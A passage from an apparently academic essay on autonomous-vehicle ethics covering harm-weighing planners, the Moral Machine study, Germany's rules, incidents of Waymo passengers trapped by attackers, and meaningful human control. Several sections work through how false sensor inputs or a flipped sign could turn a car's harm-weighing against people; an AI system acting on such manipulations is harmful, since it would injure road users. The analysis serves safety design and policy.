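Suppose a programmer scores the harm at 60 for leaving the bridge, 40 for hitting the bus head-on and 70 for trying to squeeze past it and failing. If the bus has a 10% chance of swerving back, squeezing past scores 63, so the car should hit the bus head-on. If the chance is 50%, squeezing past scores 35 and becomes the best choice.

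Estimating these probabilities in a fraction of a second is a hard engineering problem. Setting the severity scores requires moral judgment, because someone has to decide how a death compares with several broken legs and whether a passenger counts the same as a stranger. A human driver faces these questions in the moment, if at all, but a programmer answers them months or years before the crash, for every car that runs the software.

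### Trolley cases and the Moral Machine

Arguments about the scores usually start from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the common version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people would pull the lever but would not push someone onto the track to stop the trolley. One person dies in either case, so these people apparently care about more than the number of deaths.

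Edmond Awad and colleagues turned the problem into an online game and reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Players saw 13 illustrated dilemmas in which a driverless car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in nine respects, including size, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

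Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards people who crossed illegally.

These answers would make a poor specification for a car. The players were volunteers, with young men heavily overrepresented. They knew everyone's age and exactly who would die, information no car has. They also had to choose one group or the other and could not answer that age or status should make no difference. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), most took it.

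Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, made the choice feel more like driving by putting 189 people at the wheel of a car in virtual reality, with human figures in both lanes. When one lane held a single adult and the other two or six, only seven people drove at the larger group. Moving the lone figure onto the pavement made little difference, even though pedestrians expect to be safe there. About half the participants were consistently willing to drive off a cliff to spare others.

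Participants who sacrificed themselves in the virtual test were in no real danger, however, and some said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone. People may also choose differently when buying a car. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) notes that most consumers approve in principle of cars that put other people's lives first but do not want to ride in one.

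### Small risks on ordinary trips

A common objection is that such dilemmas hardly ever happen. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, said in 2016 that its cars had never had to choose between two people, and that the right answer would almost always be to brake. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) similarly criticizes researchers for concentrating on extreme scenarios and neglecting everyday ones.

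In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall agrees that the trolley problem is unrealistic, but he thinks it is too simple rather than too hard. It involves one decision with known consequences, while a car makes many decisions whose consequences are uncertain. He concludes that driving involves ethical choices much more often than the trolley problem suggests, because a car is always distributing risk. If it crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room, it moves some risk from the cyclist to its passenger and oncoming traffic.

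Suppose that passing close to a cyclist has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring them, while crossing the line to leave more room has a 1 in 400,000 chance of injuring someone else. The risks in a single pass are too small to seem like a dilemma, but a fleet that passes a million cyclists would injure about ten of them if it kept to its lane, or two or three other people if it crossed the line. Whoever sets the passing distance chooses between those groups, even if they think of it as a matter of comfort.

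Severe cases still occur. Goodall describes a car boxed in at a traffic light as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and software, the car could not escape. A large fleet will eventually meet such situations, and the car involved will respond in some way whether or not anyone planned its response.

### The German rules

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued rules that cover unavoidable crashes. Under Rule 7, protecting people takes priority over protecting animals or property.

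Rule 8 concerns true dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The Commission holds that the right decision depends on the details of the situation, so nobody can standardise it in advance or program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. A court may decide afterwards not to blame a driver who killed one person to save several, but in the Commission's view, that judgement about one case cannot simply become a general instruction to software.

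Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition, which rules out the strong preference for the young seen in the Moral Machine. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, and forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing those who are not involved. But general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the rule.

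The last two parts of Rule 9 are hard to reconcile. A car that swerves towards one person to avoid three reduces the number of injuries, but it also seems to offset one victim against the others. The best way to make sense of the rule is to distinguish setting a general policy from choosing a particular victim. Before anyone knows who will be in the road, everyone can accept a policy that lowers their own risk, but a person the car has chosen to hit to reduce the number of injuries has no such reason to accept it. This distinction is weaker when the software makes its choice after detecting both parties.

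Parliament wrote part of this into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. If a vehicle with an autonomous driving function cannot avoid endangering one person or another, its accident-avoidance system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The Act does not settle whether the system may consider how many people each option would endanger.

### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a harm-weighing rule that runs throughout the drive, in emergencies and out of them. At every time step, the planner generates many possible trajectories. For each one, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected:

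risk = p × H.

Here *p* is the probability of a collision, which comes from a neural network's forecast of where other road users will go. *H* is the harm if the collision happens, on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends mainly on how abruptly the crash would change a person's velocity:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between the two paths. If a 2,000-kilogram car at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist who is crossing its path at 5 metres per second and weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's velocity changes by 10.7 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A curve fitted to American crash data converts this change into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people outside them. The model ignores age, sex and property damage.

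The planner then sets aside trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no others remain. It might therefore stay behind a group of cyclists because overtaking is too dangerous. Among the acceptable trajectories, it chooses the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and progress. If none is acceptable, it considers risk alone. The cost of risk combines four further principles:

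J = w_B (J_B − J_R) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M.

- *J_B* is the average risk, so this term favours the least total harm.
- *J_E* is the average difference in risk between road users, which penalises loading the danger onto one of them.
- *J_M* depends on the worst harm that could befall anyone, however unlikely it is.
- *J_R* is a discount that gives less weight to the risk of those responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. Motor vehicles always get a small discount because of their mass.

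The planner's choice depends heavily on the weights *w*. Suppose one trajectory puts a risk of 0.020 on a cyclist and none on the passenger, and another puts 0.012 on each. The first has a lower average risk, 0.010 compared with 0.012, but the difference in risk between the two people is 0.020, compared with zero for the second. If the two principles have equal weight and the others are left out, the planner takes the second trajectory, which has 20% more total risk but shares it evenly.

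Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner that protected only its own vehicle and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks each planner produced. The ethical planner put much less risk on other road users than the selfish one did, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to the vehicle itself was similar. In the simulated crashes, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. The researchers attributed this partly to the small number of accidents and partly to inaccuracies in the risk model.

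The other road users in these simulations never reacted to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle. That principle is also the most contentious of the five. The planner can detect that a pedestrian has run into the road illegally, but not that they are running from an attacker.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise planners of this type for estimating risk only from the vehicle's point of view. A driver doesn't know what a car in their blind spot is about to do, even though the car's exact path may already be planned. Geisslinger's planner calculates harm separately for each party, so the criticism applies mainly to its treatment of uncertainty. In 683 simulated scenarios, Tolksdorf and colleagues found that a planner which also considered other people's uncertainty could lower their risk by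 8% to 22%, while raising the vehicle's own by 7% to 9%. A planner that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put so much risk on its own vehicle. The simulated road users did not react to the car either, and the researchers assigned their levels of uncertainty by hand.

Neither study determines how much weight each person's safety should have. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to set the weights, and suggest they might differ between countries or even individuals. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who likewise insist that the public has to decide whom to save.

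### Driving without ethics

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue that none of these calculations is moral reasoning, because software manipulates numbers without understanding what they stand for, and a concept like dignity cannot be computed. Calling the car a moral agent also encourages people to hold the car responsible for what it does.

They argue that designers still need to consider ethics. They imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no views about age or sex, but its behaviour discriminates, and its designers ought to prevent that. A car is similar. In normal driving it can keep everyone safe, but in a dilemma it cannot satisfy everyone's claims and needs a rule for handling them.

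Their own proposal, Ethical Valence Theory, treats each road user as having a claim on the car's behaviour and lets designers choose among several ways of settling conflicts. One of their example rules would always put the safety of child pedestrians ahead of the passenger's safety or comfort. That rule sorts people by age, which would be hard to reconcile with the German rules. "Without ethics" therefore describes the machine, not its design. A car built this way still weighs harms, so it needs true information about the people around it as much as Geisslinger's planner does.

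A more thorough alternative is to stop comparing victims. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the engineer Chris Gerdes proposes that a car should owe a duty of care to everyone on the road. If a cyclist swerves in front of it, the car must do everything physically possible to avoid them, even crossing a double yellow line if the other lane is empty. But it may not swerve into another car that was obeying the law, so the conflict stays between the car and the cyclist who caused it.

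Gerdes argues that nobody can predict the injuries from a particular collision well enough to make a utilitarian calculation. He also thinks that people who follow the rules should have nothing to fear from the car. His position is attractive, but a car that followed it would hit three people who had stumbled into the road rather than risk a minor collision with one uninvolved driver. It is also unclear what his position requires when nobody caused the danger, as with a sinkhole, or when swerving would endanger only the car's own passenger.

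### What developers say their vehicles do

Gerdes developed his proposal with Ford, which was using it in 2023 to write requirements for automated vehicles. He says manufacturers generally reject harm-counting and say they are programming cars to be safe, not programming trolley problems. He accepts this, but adds that it is still fair to ask what their cars would do. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) likewise finds comparatively little discussion of trolley problems in industry reports.

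*How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) lists five rules that Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, gives its software. The car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way aggressively. It must be careful where visibility is poor, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. In the company's simulations, no accidents occurred if every driver obeyed all five rules. The last rule resembles Gerdes's, and neither specifies whom the car should hit.

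Waymo has said more about how its cars handle crashes with animals than with people. Its director of product management, David Margines, told Berk that for large animals the car prioritises reducing the potential for human injury, and that for small ones it accounts for the danger of braking or swerving. Weighing harms in this way is fairly uncontroversial. Waymo (2022) describes collision tests that also assess how well the software mitigates crashes, which implies some measure of severity. But the company does not seem to have published a rule for choosing between people, and an outsider cannot tell whether its cars lack such a rule or learned one implicitly from training.

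### A crowd that is not there

Suppose a car has a simple harm-weighing rule. Its software reports three people in the lane ahead with probability *q*, and the car is too close to stop. If they are there and the car brakes in its lane, it will injure each of them with probability 0.2, so the expected number of injuries from staying in lane is 0.6*q*. Swerving into a barrier would miss them but injure the passenger with probability 0.3. The car therefore swerves when 0.6*q* is greater than 0.3, or when *q* is greater than 0.5.

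The rule counts people and ignores who they are, and many people would find it reasonable. Suppose an attacker feeds the sensors false data, and the software assigns a probability of 0.9 to three people being on a road that is actually empty. The car calculates 0.54 expected injuries from staying in lane and 0.3 from swerving, so it swerves.

| What is actually ahead | Expected injuries if the car brakes in lane | Expected injuries if it swerves |
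|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0.3 |

Nobody was in danger until the car tried to protect pedestrians who did not exist. The attacker did not have to touch the steering or alter the rule, and the attack works more reliably the more reliably the car follows the rule. If there were a cyclist beside the car instead of a barrier, the same method could injure the cyclist rather than someone in the car, provided the software counted one cyclist as a smaller loss than three pedestrians.

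A car that only brakes in its lane is harder to exploit this way. A phantom can make it stop suddenly, and another vehicle may hit it from behind, but the attacker cannot make it leave the road. In a real emergency, braking only in its lane results in 0.3 more injuries, because the car will not swerve to save three people.

Over *E* real emergencies and *A* successful phantom attacks, the harm-weighing car causes 0.3(*E* + *A*) injuries and the braking car causes 0.6*E*, so the harm-weighing rule is better only while real emergencies outnumber successful attacks. If each false stop also causes 0.05 injuries from rear-end collisions, the break-even point rises slightly, to six attacks for every five emergencies. Emergencies with exactly this structure are rare, as Goodall's critics point out, so it would not take many attacks to make the harm-weighing rule worse. But there is no established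 case of such an attack on a public road, and without attacks the harm-weighing rule is better.

Raising the threshold would help against ordinary sensor errors, but not much against an attacker. If the car swerves only when *q* exceeds 0.8, the attacker can aim for a reading of 0.99. Attacks also change how often a high reading comes from a real person. A reading of 0.9 may be accurate in ordinary traffic, where nine out of ten such reports come from real people. But if there are ten attacks for every real emergency, only one report in eleven does, and the expected harm from braking is actually about 0.05 injuries. The car can't correct for this because nobody knows how many attacks to expect.

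Geisslinger's planner has the same weakness in a more complicated form. Its probabilities cover where other road users will go, not whether they exist, so a convincing phantom would enter the calculation as a real person. A phantom could also raise the risk of every trajectory above the acceptable maximum, and the planner would then stop considering comfort and progress. Because the term for the worst possible harm does not depend on probability, even an unlikely collision with a phantom could influence the choice of trajectory. Geisslinger and colleagues did not test the planner against false inputs.

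An attacker could also exploit the responsibility discount. At the altered stop sign, the car's software might wrongly give the car priority and classify the cyclist, whom the sign protects, as breaking the rules. A discount of one half would then halve the weight of the cyclist's risk in the average.

The safest compromise is probably to let the car swerve only into space that its sensors show to be clear, and only if the swerve is expected to injure nobody. A phantom could then make the car change lanes but could not easily make it hurt anyone, because the attacker would also have to hide whoever was in the other lane. This rule accepts the 0.3 injuries that a harsher swerve would have avoided in a real emergency, but it still allows harmless swerves into clear space. It is close to the last of Mobileye's rules and to what Gerdes recommends, although neither adopted it to guard against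 attackers.

### Turning the rule around

Someone who can change the software can exploit harm-weighing more directly than someone who feeds it false inputs. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield started with a robot that predicted the consequences of a person's choices and stepped in to help. In three experiments, they found it very easy to modify the robot so that it competed with the person or acted against them. To help someone, a robot needs information about which outcomes are good for them, and the same information can be used to harm them.

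In a harm-weighing car, the equivalent change could be a single minus sign. The planner would then search for the trajectory with the highest risk, using the injury estimates that its designers built to protect people. This drawback is probably modest, because an intruder who controls a car's planner can drive the car into a crowd even if it has no injury estimates.

Subtler changes are more worrying. Vanderelst and Winfield warn about hackers, unscrupulous manufacturers, and robots whose users can adjust the ethical settings. A manufacturer might give its own customers slightly more weight, and no single crash would reveal it. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid told Berk that companies could have their cars favour others in the same fleet, because no regulation covered the matter. Geisslinger and colleagues' suggestion that individuals might choose their own weights carries a similar risk, since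 passengers could make themselves safer by putting cyclists in more danger. A car that only brakes has fewer settings to corrupt, but Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent such misuse and that legislation is needed.

### When the car will not move

A cautious rule can also be exploited without false data. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco stopped a Waymo by standing near it, punched its windows and shouted that he wanted to kill the three people inside for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) gives passenger Doug Fulop's account. Waymo's support line told the passengers it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. They could not drive the car themselves. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man,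 he moved away, and the car drove off.

A worse attack followed at about 3:30 a.m. on 9 May. A man kept a Waymo from moving at a traffic light by grabbing its front bumper, and he and another man smashed at the windscreen. The passenger, Sherman Watson, was in the front seat. World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗* reports that a remote assistant noticed the stationary car and called the police, but refused Watson's request to move it because it was blocked. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) records that Watson feared the men would kill him and that he may have been cut by the glass. The attack lasted about ten minutes. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reports that Waymo later refused to give him the video.

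Police in Denver believe that one man has egged Waymos at least 30 times since September, sometimes after boxing them in with his Toyota and traffic cones (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). A passenger in one of the cars told reporters that he had felt safe (Attack of the Fanboy, *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*).

These people relied on the car to detect them correctly and stop, whereas an adversarial perturbation causes detection errors. Geisslinger and colleagues foresaw similar behavior and hoped their responsibility discount would discourage pedestrians from abusing a car's caution.

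SFist asks whether the car should have tried to escape Fulop's attacker even at the risk of hitting him. A taxi driver would probably have driven off, and the law of self-defence can excuse using force against a deadly threat. The Autopian's *Waymo incident that trapped harassed passengers in car* raises the question of whether those standards can apply to a machine. They require judging that the threat is serious and that nothing gentler will work. Two men smashing a windscreen in front of a passenger might well meet that test, but a man throwing eggs clearly does not.

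Software that made a car push forward when it detected a threat would give attackers a new way to cause harm. If banging on the windows triggered it, anyone could send the car into a person standing in front. Rowdy football fans might trigger it by accident. Even at walking pace, a heavy car can knock someone down and roll over them.

The car should therefore keep its rule against driving into people, but a rule against moving whenever somebody is nearby is too broad. If a man is beating on the side window and the road ahead is empty, the car can pull away slowly without hitting him. If he is holding the front bumper and there is space behind, it may be able to reverse. Waymo could let trained staff check the cameras and order the car to move, though the car would still not take any path that a person occupies. That would not have freed a car with attackers at both ends, and somebody might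 fall as the car moved away, but it would remove the easiest way to trap passengers.

Giving staff full control of the steering would go further and restore human judgement about self-defence, but it would also create a remote driving channel that an intruder could hijack. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, points out in Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* that a human driver is also the captain of the ship, and asks who the captain is when a computer can only navigate traffic. Much of the captain's role does not involve steering. Watson could not even sound the horn, though letting the passenger do so would have endangered nobody.

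Some passengers still prefer a car without a driver. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, whose Waymo was surrounded by five men on e-bikes in Los Angeles, told The New York Times (republished in The Star) that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Waymo describes such attacks as rare, and its crash record suggests that stopping for people prevents far more injuries than it causes. That is a good reason to keep the rule, but it gives little comfort to a passenger under attack, who has no driver to get them away and only a telephone line for help.

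## Whether life-and-death decisions may be delegated to a learned system

A taxi passenger relies on the driver to judge when to stop, how closely to pass a cyclist and whether to drive away from an attacker. In a robotaxi, the company delegates those decisions to software. Delegating a decision means letting someone or something else make it while keeping the authority to set limits and take it back. People delegate decisions that could kill them to pilots, surgeons and bus drivers, so high stakes alone do not rule delegation out. But a learned system is not a person, and nobody specified most of its behavior in advance.

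### What a company hands over

A company can delegate decisions to a car by letting it make a single choice, apply a policy that people have already set, or make the policy itself. A remote assistant who tells a stopped car to pull out once the road is clear delegates only the choice of when to go. Engineers who require the car to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of room have set a policy, and the car only applies it. If they instead let the car learn from recordings of human drivers how much room to leave, they also delegate part of the policy-making.

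Suppose engineers train a driving system to imitate human drivers, using 10,000 recordings of drivers passing cyclists. In 9,000 of them, the driver leaves 1.5 metres. In the remaining 1,000, there is oncoming traffic, and the driver squeezes past at 0.8 metres instead of waiting. A system that imitates these drivers well will also squeeze past when there is oncoming traffic. This is a policy of endangering cyclists to save passengers a few seconds, although no engineer chose it or wrote it into the code. The average gap in testing would be 1.43 metres, which looks safe.

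Goodall wrote in 2014 that the vehicle, "or the programmer in advance", must decide how much risk to accept. Neither description quite fits here. The engineers chose the recordings, the training method and the tests, but not the 0.8 metres. They can still overrule that distance, for instance with a separate check that rejects any path closer than 1.2 metres, but they will do so only if someone thinks to look at how the car behaves around oncoming traffic.

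### The case for letting machines drive

Some philosophers think that delegation will become a duty. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue roughly as follows:

1. People may endanger others on the road only as far as getting about requires.
2. Once automated vehicles are safer for third parties than human drivers, anyone who takes the wheel adds an unnecessary danger.
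3. Adding an unnecessary danger of this kind is what makes drunk driving wrong.
4. So human driving will become wrong as well, and the law should eventually forbid it.

Conversely, they hold by the same standard that it is unethical to sell driverless vehicles until the vehicles are safer than human drivers.

Actual road policy fits badly with the opening premise. Lower speed limits and devices that stop cars from speeding would save lives, yet few people demand either. Sparrow and Howard reply that drivers see a speed limiter as a restriction and a self-driving car as an improvement, so the public will have less sympathy for people who refuse the car. This prediction about attitudes doesn't show that refusing is wrong. A better reply is that giving up driving is often a very small loss to a person, whereas slower traffic makes everyone's trips longer. This reply works only where a good automated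 service is available and affordable.

The comparison in the second premise is also complicated because a small share of drivers cause most deaths. A vehicle could therefore be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. A careful driver who switched to it would take on risk for other people's benefit. Sparrow and Howard think engineers would soon improve vehicles from the level of the average driver to that of the best, and that governments should in any case try to save the most lives when they set public health policy. Waymo's large safety advantage over the average driver makes the first reply more plausible than it was in 2017, although nobody has reliable crash rates for careful drivers alone.

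Someone might also reject the comparison with drunk drivers because they chose to impair themselves. But a person whose eyesight is failing hasn't chosen to see badly, and should still stop driving if there is a safe alternative. The cyclist's complaint is that the danger was avoidable. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that drunk driving multiplies the risk many times, and a small difference in safety would not justify the same condemnation.

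In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) reach a similar conclusion by comparing automated vehicles with compulsory vaccination. They defend a ban on making, selling and buying new standard vehicles if certain conditions hold. Sparrow and Howard also expect the law to begin with new cars, because the average owner keeps a car for about ten years.

All these arguments compare amounts of risk, so they will not persuade someone who thinks a machine should not make certain decisions, however few people it injures.

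### The case against

Opponents of delegation argue that a machine cannot act for moral reasons, and that the people it injures are owed an explanation and cannot challenge a decision made by an opaque system.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed the argument about moral reasons in 2015, with autonomous weapons in mind. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but does not regard anyone's suffering as a reason to hold back. They argue that if it is troubling to send such a soldier into battle, it is just as troubling to send a machine, because it cannot act for moral reasons either. They try to exempt driverless cars because these have a peaceful purpose and seldom make lethal choices. But they add that any artificial intelligence making such choices should have to meet a high bar, which perhaps none could meet.

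The exemption is doubtful for two reasons. Dombrovszki (*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2021) objects that Purves and his colleagues never say how many lethal decisions a machine may make before their argument applies to it. And if Goodall is right that a car distributes risk throughout every trip, its morally serious decisions are not rare.

A stronger objection is that a machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that, in terms of reasons for acting, such a machine is preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Similarly, a human driver may tailgate a cyclist out of anger, which a robotaxi does not feel. Purves and his colleagues could answer that good conduct involves recognising the cyclist as someone who matters, not just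 lacking malice. That is true of people, but a cyclist has little reason to accept a higher chance of injury just to have a driver who is capable of caring.

Concern for others helps a driver cope with situations that no rule covers. A driver who cares about a wobbling child will slow down even without having met that exact situation before. A learned system may also slow down if its training included something similar. The argument about moral reasons is therefore partly about unusual situations, and developers can test for some of these.

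Evans and colleagues would object to the whole argument because, in their view, a car's software does no moral reasoning, and the moral reasons belong to the people who build limits on harm into it. This is convincing for a minimum passing distance that an engineer wrote, but less convincing for the learned habit of passing with only 0.8 metres to spare, which nobody had a reason for. Designers can supply such reasons only if they look for what the system has learned and then decide whether to keep it.

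The cyclist at the altered stop sign has a claim to know both why the car did not stop and why the company thought it acceptable to run a car that could fail in this way. Engineers may be able to answer the first question from the car's records, but the second requires a justification, which information about a neural network cannot provide.

A defender of delegation can point out that human drivers' decisions are hard to explain too. After hitting a cyclist, many drivers can say only that they "didn't see" the person, and they cannot inspect their own visual system to find out why. A car at least keeps recordings. But people know from lifelong experience how human attention fails, and they can question the driver. Explaining a failure also matters more when cars share software, because the explanation helps predict whether other cars will fail in the same way.

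Nobody can challenge a manoeuvre in the second it takes to happen. To challenge it afterwards, the cyclist needs an independent expert who has access to the recordings and the software and can rerun the approach without the patches. The expert can do this without understanding every connection in the network, so an opaque system can still be challenged. If the company withholds the recordings and software, however, the cyclist cannot mount a challenge, even if the system is easy to understand.

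It would also be wrong to insist on explanations regardless of the harm this causes. If a transparent system would injure 130 people a year and an opaque one 100, better explanations for the injured would hardly justify injuring 30 more people. However, this comparison holds only if the figure of 100 is reliable, and opacity makes it harder to rule out weaknesses that an attacker could find. The claim to an explanation is therefore a reason to demand records, access and strong safety evidence before allowing an opaque system on the road, but not to ban every such system.

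### Meaningful human control

The idea of "meaningful human control" is an attempt to specify what people must retain when they delegate to machines. It began as a demand in the debate on autonomous weapons, where hardly anyone had defined it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

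Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. It must behave correctly if those facts change, not only in the cases already tested. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error but relied on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a detector could recognise every ordinary stop sign by features that a few patches disrupt. No detector is perfect, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a threshold for reliability.

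Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or runs the system be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a human to approve each manoeuvre. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that having a human "in the loop" is enough for meaningful human control, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They also accept that a system under such control can still do wrong, because the people controlling it may have bad aims.

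In a driverless fleet, remote assistants can improve tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want an automated car to follow all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road. Goodall gives the example of a branch in the lane. A sensible driver would cross the double yellow line if nothing was coming, but a car that applied the law literally would wait until someone cleared the branch. A remote assistant can look at the scene and approve a path around the branch.

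This help arrives only if the car's software detects a problem and requests it, which it would not do at the altered stop sign. Asking assistants to watch the fleet constantly would add little, because an assistant with 40 cars could give each one only 90 seconds of attention an hour. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) does not count monitoring as a separate kind of remote work, because a person can monitor effectively only with a defined objective, such as something specific to detect or react to. A defined objective is not sufficient, though, since the assistant in Austin had to answer one precise question about a school bus and got it wrong.

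An assistant usually could not step in at the last moment either. Sparrow and Howard report that a person who has stopped paying attention needs at least two seconds, and perhaps more than thirty, to understand the situation and take over. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 22 metres in two seconds and 335 metres in thirty. Sparrow and Howard expect remote operators to do worse than people in the car, because they have had less chance to follow events and may be responsible for many vehicles.

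Letting the remote worker drive the car does not necessarily solve this. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) explains that a remote driver's camera images arrive with a delay and show only part of the surroundings. Some designs therefore let automatic emergency braking override the remote driver, which protects people when the driver makes a mistake. But if an attacker has created a phantom obstacle, the override could stop the car even though the driver can see that the road is empty.

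Tracing depends more on how a company divides its knowledge than on how many assistants it employs. A perception engineer may know that patches can fool the camera but assume that the operations team will keep cars away from risky junctions, while the operations manager may accept responsibility for the routes but overestimate the camera. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that tracing fails if nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The assistant rarely has both, because answering questions about individual scenes teaches them little about how the system was trained.

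A company can close this gap by appointing someone who knows the system's test results and known weaknesses and has the power to act on them. That person would need to know, for example, that only the camera detects the stop sign at certain junctions, and be able to keep cars away from them until the sign is on the map. They would not need to know what each number in the network does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot safely interact with cyclists. People can gain control over a system by limiting where it operates as well as by improving it.

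An outsider would struggle to check whether a fleet meets either condition. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) finds that researchers generally lack methods for directly evaluating whether the interaction between drivers and automation supports meaningful human control. It evaluates this by combining behavioural measurements with questionnaires and interviews, but for cars with a human driver. A robotaxi has no driver to question, and American companies have refused to disclose how often their remote assistants step in.

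### Whether being easy to deceive is a separate objection

Gill and colleagues doubted that society should trust lives to systems that a knowledgeable person can so easily influence. If the worry is only that attacks cause crashes, it adds nothing new in principle, because an estimate of a vehicle's safety should already include those crashes. Dombrovszki likewise treats hacking as a risk to be weighed against the benefits. He points out that automated medical diagnosis and internet-connected devices are vulnerable too, and that few people would stop developing them for that reason.

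This leaves out whose purposes the car serves, which matters for delegation. A company that delegates driving expects the car to serve the company's purposes, within limits the company has set. When someone puts patches on a stop sign, the car's movement partly serves that person's purposes instead, even if the junction is empty and nobody gets hurt. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail the tracing condition to brainwashed people, whose behaviour responds to somebody's reasons but not their own. The comparison fits a deceived car rather well, although the attacker usually controls only one part of what the car does.

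But people can lose control of a human delegate in the same way. A man in a fake police uniform could send a family's chauffeur down the wrong road, or a kidnapper could bribe the chauffeur to hand over his passengers. Hardly anyone concludes from this that employing a chauffeur is wrong. The family should check his references, tell him what to do if something seems wrong, and dismiss him if he turns out to be dishonest.

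Software is safer than a chauffeur in one respect, because it cannot be bribed or frightened into betraying a passenger, although its engineers can be. But a chauffeur may realise that he has been deceived. If someone posing as a police officer sends him down the wrong road, he will probably hear later that no officer was posted there, and warn others. A learned system that misreads a sign with high confidence may record nothing unusual, and the next car can make the same mistake an hour later.

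A simple model shows how much this matters. If each successful deception has an independent probability *d* of raising an alarm, and the first alarm ends the attack, then

expected number of successful deceptions = 1/d.

If half of all deceived chauffeurs notice and report the deception, an attacker can expect to succeed twice. If only one deceived car in a hundred raises an alarm, the attacker can expect to succeed 100 times. The company could reduce that to ten by comparing camera detections with the map after each trip, if the comparison revealed one deception in ten. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a company can do a great deal of good by detecting deception sooner, even if it cannot prevent it.

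Vulnerability to deception is a distinct concern that sets conditions on delegation but does not rule it out. A company should have people try to deceive its cars before attackers do, keep records that would reveal a successful attack, and be able to withdraw the fleet quickly. The conditions should be strictest when the company lets the system form the policy as well as apply it, because nobody can list in advance all the inputs that might change what a learned system does. A company that cannot meet these conditions, or that knows of a serious weakness and leaves it in place, should not delegate the driving at all.

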